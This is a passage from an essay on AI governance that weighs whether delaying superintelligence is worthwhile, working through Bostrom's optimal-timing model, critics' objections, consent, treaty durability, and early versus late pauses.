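Another proposal would make companies reserve perhaps 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety work that outsiders can examine, leaving 5% for everything else. Kokotajlo put a milder version to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He cited estimates that the leading companies use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that to around 10%. The other 40% could then go to customers or safety research, so companies would lose less money than in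 a full pause.

A domestic rule avoids the problem of Chinese inspectors in American data centres. It relies instead on Chinese developers continuing to learn from American models. If Chinese developers could keep improving without American models, a long American slowdown would eventually give China the lead, as Vinge's argument predicts.

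## Whether a longer interim period is worth having

Plan A would delay superintelligence by ten years, and a stricter treaty might delay it for longer. The case for such a delay has three premises, any of which could be false: more time lowers the chance of catastrophe, it lets institutions adapt before the event horizon, and its benefits outweigh its harms.

### What has to be true

The first premise holds only if people use the time. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September did some good because the company spent it attacking its own security and repairing it. A power failure that stopped the same training run for 11 days would probably not have led to this work. Safety researchers keep working through an accidental delay, but nobody moves money or staff into safety because of it.

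The kind of delay matters too. If it postpones the run-up, researchers get more time before the most capable systems exist, but must guess what those systems will be like. If it stretches the run-up, they get more time with systems that resemble the final ones. If it builds up an overhang, they may have less time when they need it most.

Institutions don't adapt just because years pass. Regulators mostly react to accidents, so ten uneventful years might leave them hardly better prepared than one. A delay helps more if governments have already started work that takes a fixed time, such as training inspectors.

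How much people would lose from a delay depends on what superintelligence could do for them. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence could save most of them, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. If it only made people richer, they would lose a year of extra wealth.

### Bostrom's calculation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the deaths during a delay against the gain in safety. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, who may die while waiting for a better surgeon.

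Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. In his simplest model, these people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence either kills everyone at once or lowers their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. An immediate launch raises life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is slightly more than 40.

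That comparison is between launching now and never launching. People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 0.025), $m_1$ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), $p_0$ the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and $r$ the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. The wait that gives the highest life expectancy is

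$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

One row of Bostrom's table assumes that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Then $r = -\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105, and $(m_0+r)/(m_0-m_1)$ is $0.1304/0.0243$, or about 5.37. The best wait is therefore $\ln(5.37\,p_0)/0.105$ years:

| Risk if launched today | $5.37\,p_0$ | Best wait |
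|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.27 | None |
| 20% | 1.07 | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.68 | 9.4 years |
| 80% | 4.29 | 13.8 years |
| 95% | 5.10 | 15.5 years |

If waiting is worthwhile at all, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. At a risk of 30%, another year of research lowers the risk by three percentage points. About 2.5% of people die in that year, but there is a 30% chance that the launch would have killed them anyway, so the loss is only about 1.8 points and waiting is worthwhile. At a risk of 15%, the gain is 1.5 points and the loss is about 2.1, so people have already waited too long. If the risk starts at 50%, about a fifth of the people now alive die before the best launch date, but average life expectancy rises from 700 years with an immediate launch to about 910.

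In the model, the best wait before launch is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait is 9.4 years if research removes 10% of the risk a year. If research removes 90% a year, the wait is only 1.7 years, because the work is soon done. If it removes only 1% a year, people should launch immediately, because waiting achieves too little. With no progress at all, they should launch immediately even at a 95% risk, but never launch if the risk is above 97%. The model therefore supports a temporary delay only if people use it to reduce the risk.

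### Assumptions that change the answer

Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on his specific numbers, which change with his assumptions. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is 8 months. It rises to 2.6 years if people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls to zero. If people are also reluctant to stake the life they have on a much longer one, it is 1.1 years.

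Other changes matter more. The table below applies Bostrom's formula to three of them, with research still removing 10% of the risk each year.

| Assumption | Launch when risk falls to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's original | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Superintelligence raises life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years | 6.4% | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| Ordinary medicine soon raises it from 40 to 80 years | 10.0% | 6.6 years | 15.3 years |
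| People die at today's actual rate during the wait | 6.0% | 11.4 years | 20.1 years |

The last row is adjusted for a simplification that exaggerates the harm of short delays. Bostrom converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. But only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year (170,000 people a day), because most people alive are not yet old. Their death rate will rise as they age, so the true waits would be somewhat shorter than the row shows, though still much longer than 8 months.

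DaystarEld, a commenter on the paper, objects that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life substantially without superintelligence. Bostrom does calculate what would happen if death rates fell sharply, and says it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that medicine would soon slow age-related decline by 90%. A paper about timing should therefore estimate how likely such an advance is.

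In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He thereby partly conceded the objection. Better treatments are probably most likely to appear during an interim period in which AI speeds up research, although clinical trials would still take years. If those treatments came, a longer interim period would lead to fewer deaths than it would without them.

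### People who do not exist yet

Counting future people changes the answer far more than any of these adjustments. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that each year of delay in colonising the universe loses a huge number of lives worth living. But he concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should maximise safety rather than speed, because a delay loses only a small part of the future that extinction would lose entirely. If humanity could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose one hundred-millionth of that time, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction would justify the delay.

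On this view, the main limit on waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Bostrom's 2026 formula gives a rough estimate of how long to wait if $m_0$ is set to that yearly chance and $m_1$ is close to zero. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is 29 years when the yearly chance of destruction from other dangers is 0.1%, and 8 years when it is 1%. The calculation assumes that research keeps up this pace for decades, which is doubtful.

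Bostrom's two papers don't contradict each other, because he counts different people's interests in each. In the comments, he says he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more complex, more plausible view. Even a small concern for posterity would make the wait much longer. One commenter reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20%, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Those people could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall to about 6% according to the formula.

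Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, objected that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity might well have died out if they had. He added that governments plan nuclear waste storage for hundreds of years, so they evidently care about people who don't exist yet. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on their present citizens. Both are right, but governments can care less about future people without being indifferent to whether there are any. The objection shows that a person-affecting view shouldn't decide the matter alone, which Bostrom accepts.

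The mathematician Olle Häggström is less forgiving in *Full speed ahead!*, where he calls the restriction to living people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless recommendations as merely the results of a calculation. This is a little unfair, because the paper says it doesn't imply support for any policy. But its abstract presents the surgery comparison as simply correct, and most readers will remember the comparison better than the restriction.

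### Who may take the risk

Surgeons ask for the patient's consent, and Häggström thinks developers should likewise have consent from at least "a solid majority of the world's population" before they build superintelligence. He doesn't require everyone's agreement, because that would amount to a ban. He also doubts that people want what Bostrom's model assumes. He expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000.

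Consent matters partly because people's interests differ. Under Bostrom's formula, somebody with a 5% chance of dying this year should want a launch as soon as the risk falls to about 32%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to bring, and so loses almost nothing by waiting another year. Bostrom infers that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy that prioritizes the worst off would bring it forward. But this doesn't show that old people are entitled to risk the lives of the young.

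The model also treats some very different outcomes as equal. Bostrom notes that his risk of extinction can also represent the share of people expected to die. In the simplest version, a launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone is therefore as good as one that is certain to kill a random half of humanity. A commenter pointed out that nearly everyone would find the second launch monstrous, and that the first is arguably worse because it might leave nobody alive. Bostrom replied that going out and killing people may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't excuse a company that knowingly launches a system with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

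Delay, like a launch, affects people who haven't agreed to it. A person with cancer might die because governments stopped the research that would have led to a cure. Most people think exposing someone to death takes more justification than withholding an uncertain cure, so the two cases aren't equal. Still, a majority vote would not be much comfort to that patient, or to someone who voted against a launch.

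No institution could hold such a vote. The closest evidence is national polling, such as the Future of Life Institute's survey, in which most Americans wanted proof of safety first. This suggests that developers don't have majority consent to proceed now, at least in the United States, but it doesn't show how long people would wait, especially if they had a sick relative.

### The risks of going too slowly

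Supporters of delay also worry about its risks. In his introduction to Plan A for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists four risks of going too slowly. The biggest is that the agreement falls apart. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If countries did nothing useful with an AI agreement for fifty years, they would probably end up back where they started.

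The second risk is hidden computing power. Kokotajlo's group estimates that a country which had concealed 1.5% of its chips would need more than ten years to turn them into a decisive advantage. The third is that dangerous training eventually becomes too cheap to police. Because of these risks, Alexander wants the slowdown to end within a decade or two. His treaty examples are compatible with a longer limit, but an AI agreement might not last as long as START because it would restrain a much more profitable technology than missiles.

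Finally, Alexander mentions other dangers that accumulate during a delay: nuclear war, engineered pandemics, falling fertility and increasingly dysfunctional politics. He worries much less about these than about dangerous AI in five years. But as safety research lowers the risk from AI, the other risks add up, until at some point waiting does more harm than good. He thinks these other risks alone would allow a delay of decades, but not centuries. The 8 and 29 years calculated above are consistent with his view, but only because of the dangers and research rates assumed.

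Alexander thinks the harms of delay would change over time. In Plan A, governments eventually give the final say over nuclear weapons to AI systems they have good reason to trust. Alexander says that if those systems recommended taking until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, people should agree, partly because medicine would probably have conquered ageing by then. That would make a very long wait less harmful, but misjudging whether the systems were trustworthy could be as disastrous as launching too early.

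Bostrom adds that a temporary pause could become permanent. Each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge might decide to wait a little longer. If they were always in fairly good health, they would also have a personal reason to wait. Competition makes this unlikely at present, but it would be a more serious worry if one international body controlled all advanced AI.

In the toy calculation of unsettled questions, an interim period of ten years instead of five left fewer questions open at the end, but put people through more years of turbulence. The longer period is probably still better if the remaining questions include who controls superintelligence, because people can recover from a decade of unemployment and protest more easily than from a permanent mistake. But after ten hard years, voters might elect a government that abandons the agreement, and they would then have suffered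 the turbulence without the benefit.

### Whether a year is worth more early or late

Bostrom advises moving quickly until a system is ready to launch, then pausing before launching it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that researchers can make much faster progress on safety when they can study the actual system and use it to help them. In his model, research removes 5% or 10% of the risk a year before the system exists. Once it exists, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, then 25% a year for the next year. After that, progress slows down again.

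On these figures, the first 1.3 years after the system is ready remove 48% of the risk. The same time spent earlier, at 5% a year, removes about 6%, so matching the late pause would take almost 13 years of early research. This is why so many of the best pauses in his tables last 1.3 years or less. In one scenario, where the system is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, people should skip those five years if they could, then pause for 1.3 years.

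A late pause also allows people to react to evidence. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, people launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Across his eight scenarios, tests lengthened the average wait in four, shortened it in four, and improved the expected result in all eight. Tests help only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

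Bostrom chose the rates of progress himself, so the advantage of a late pause is largely an assumption. The assumption is plausible, because researchers can find flaws in a real system that they could not have found in theory. But the model leaves out institutions. It does not count the laws, treaties or trained inspectors that might be lost by skipping five years, so the second premise of the case for delay does not affect the result.

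The late pause might also never happen. Companies are under the most pressure to launch when the system is nearly ready, and Bostrom says any lead they have is a matter of months. In a hard takeoff, people might not notice the right moment to pause until it had passed. One commenter compared the plan to driving towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second.

If a late pause removes 48% of the risk and an early pause that is certain to happen removes 6%, the late pause is better as long as it has at least a one-in-seven chance of happening. But if late research removes only 10% of the risk a year, twice the early rate, the late pause needs about an even chance of happening to be better.

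A year of delay may also be worth more if it comes early. In Solomonoff's equations, an early cut in spending lengthens the run-up far more than a late one, and a late halt can even shorten what remains of it. But Bostrom warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse another when it would help more.

A late year of delay is probably worth more for research on the AI system itself, provided that researchers can keep the system under control while they study it. For institutions, an early year is worth more, because people have to find the chips, build the monitoring devices and agree on what would trigger a halt before they can enforce one. Much of this work can begin without slowing AI down. But if it takes five years and superintelligence is three years away, two years of early delay could be the most valuable of all, because without them nobody would be able to enforce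 a late pause.
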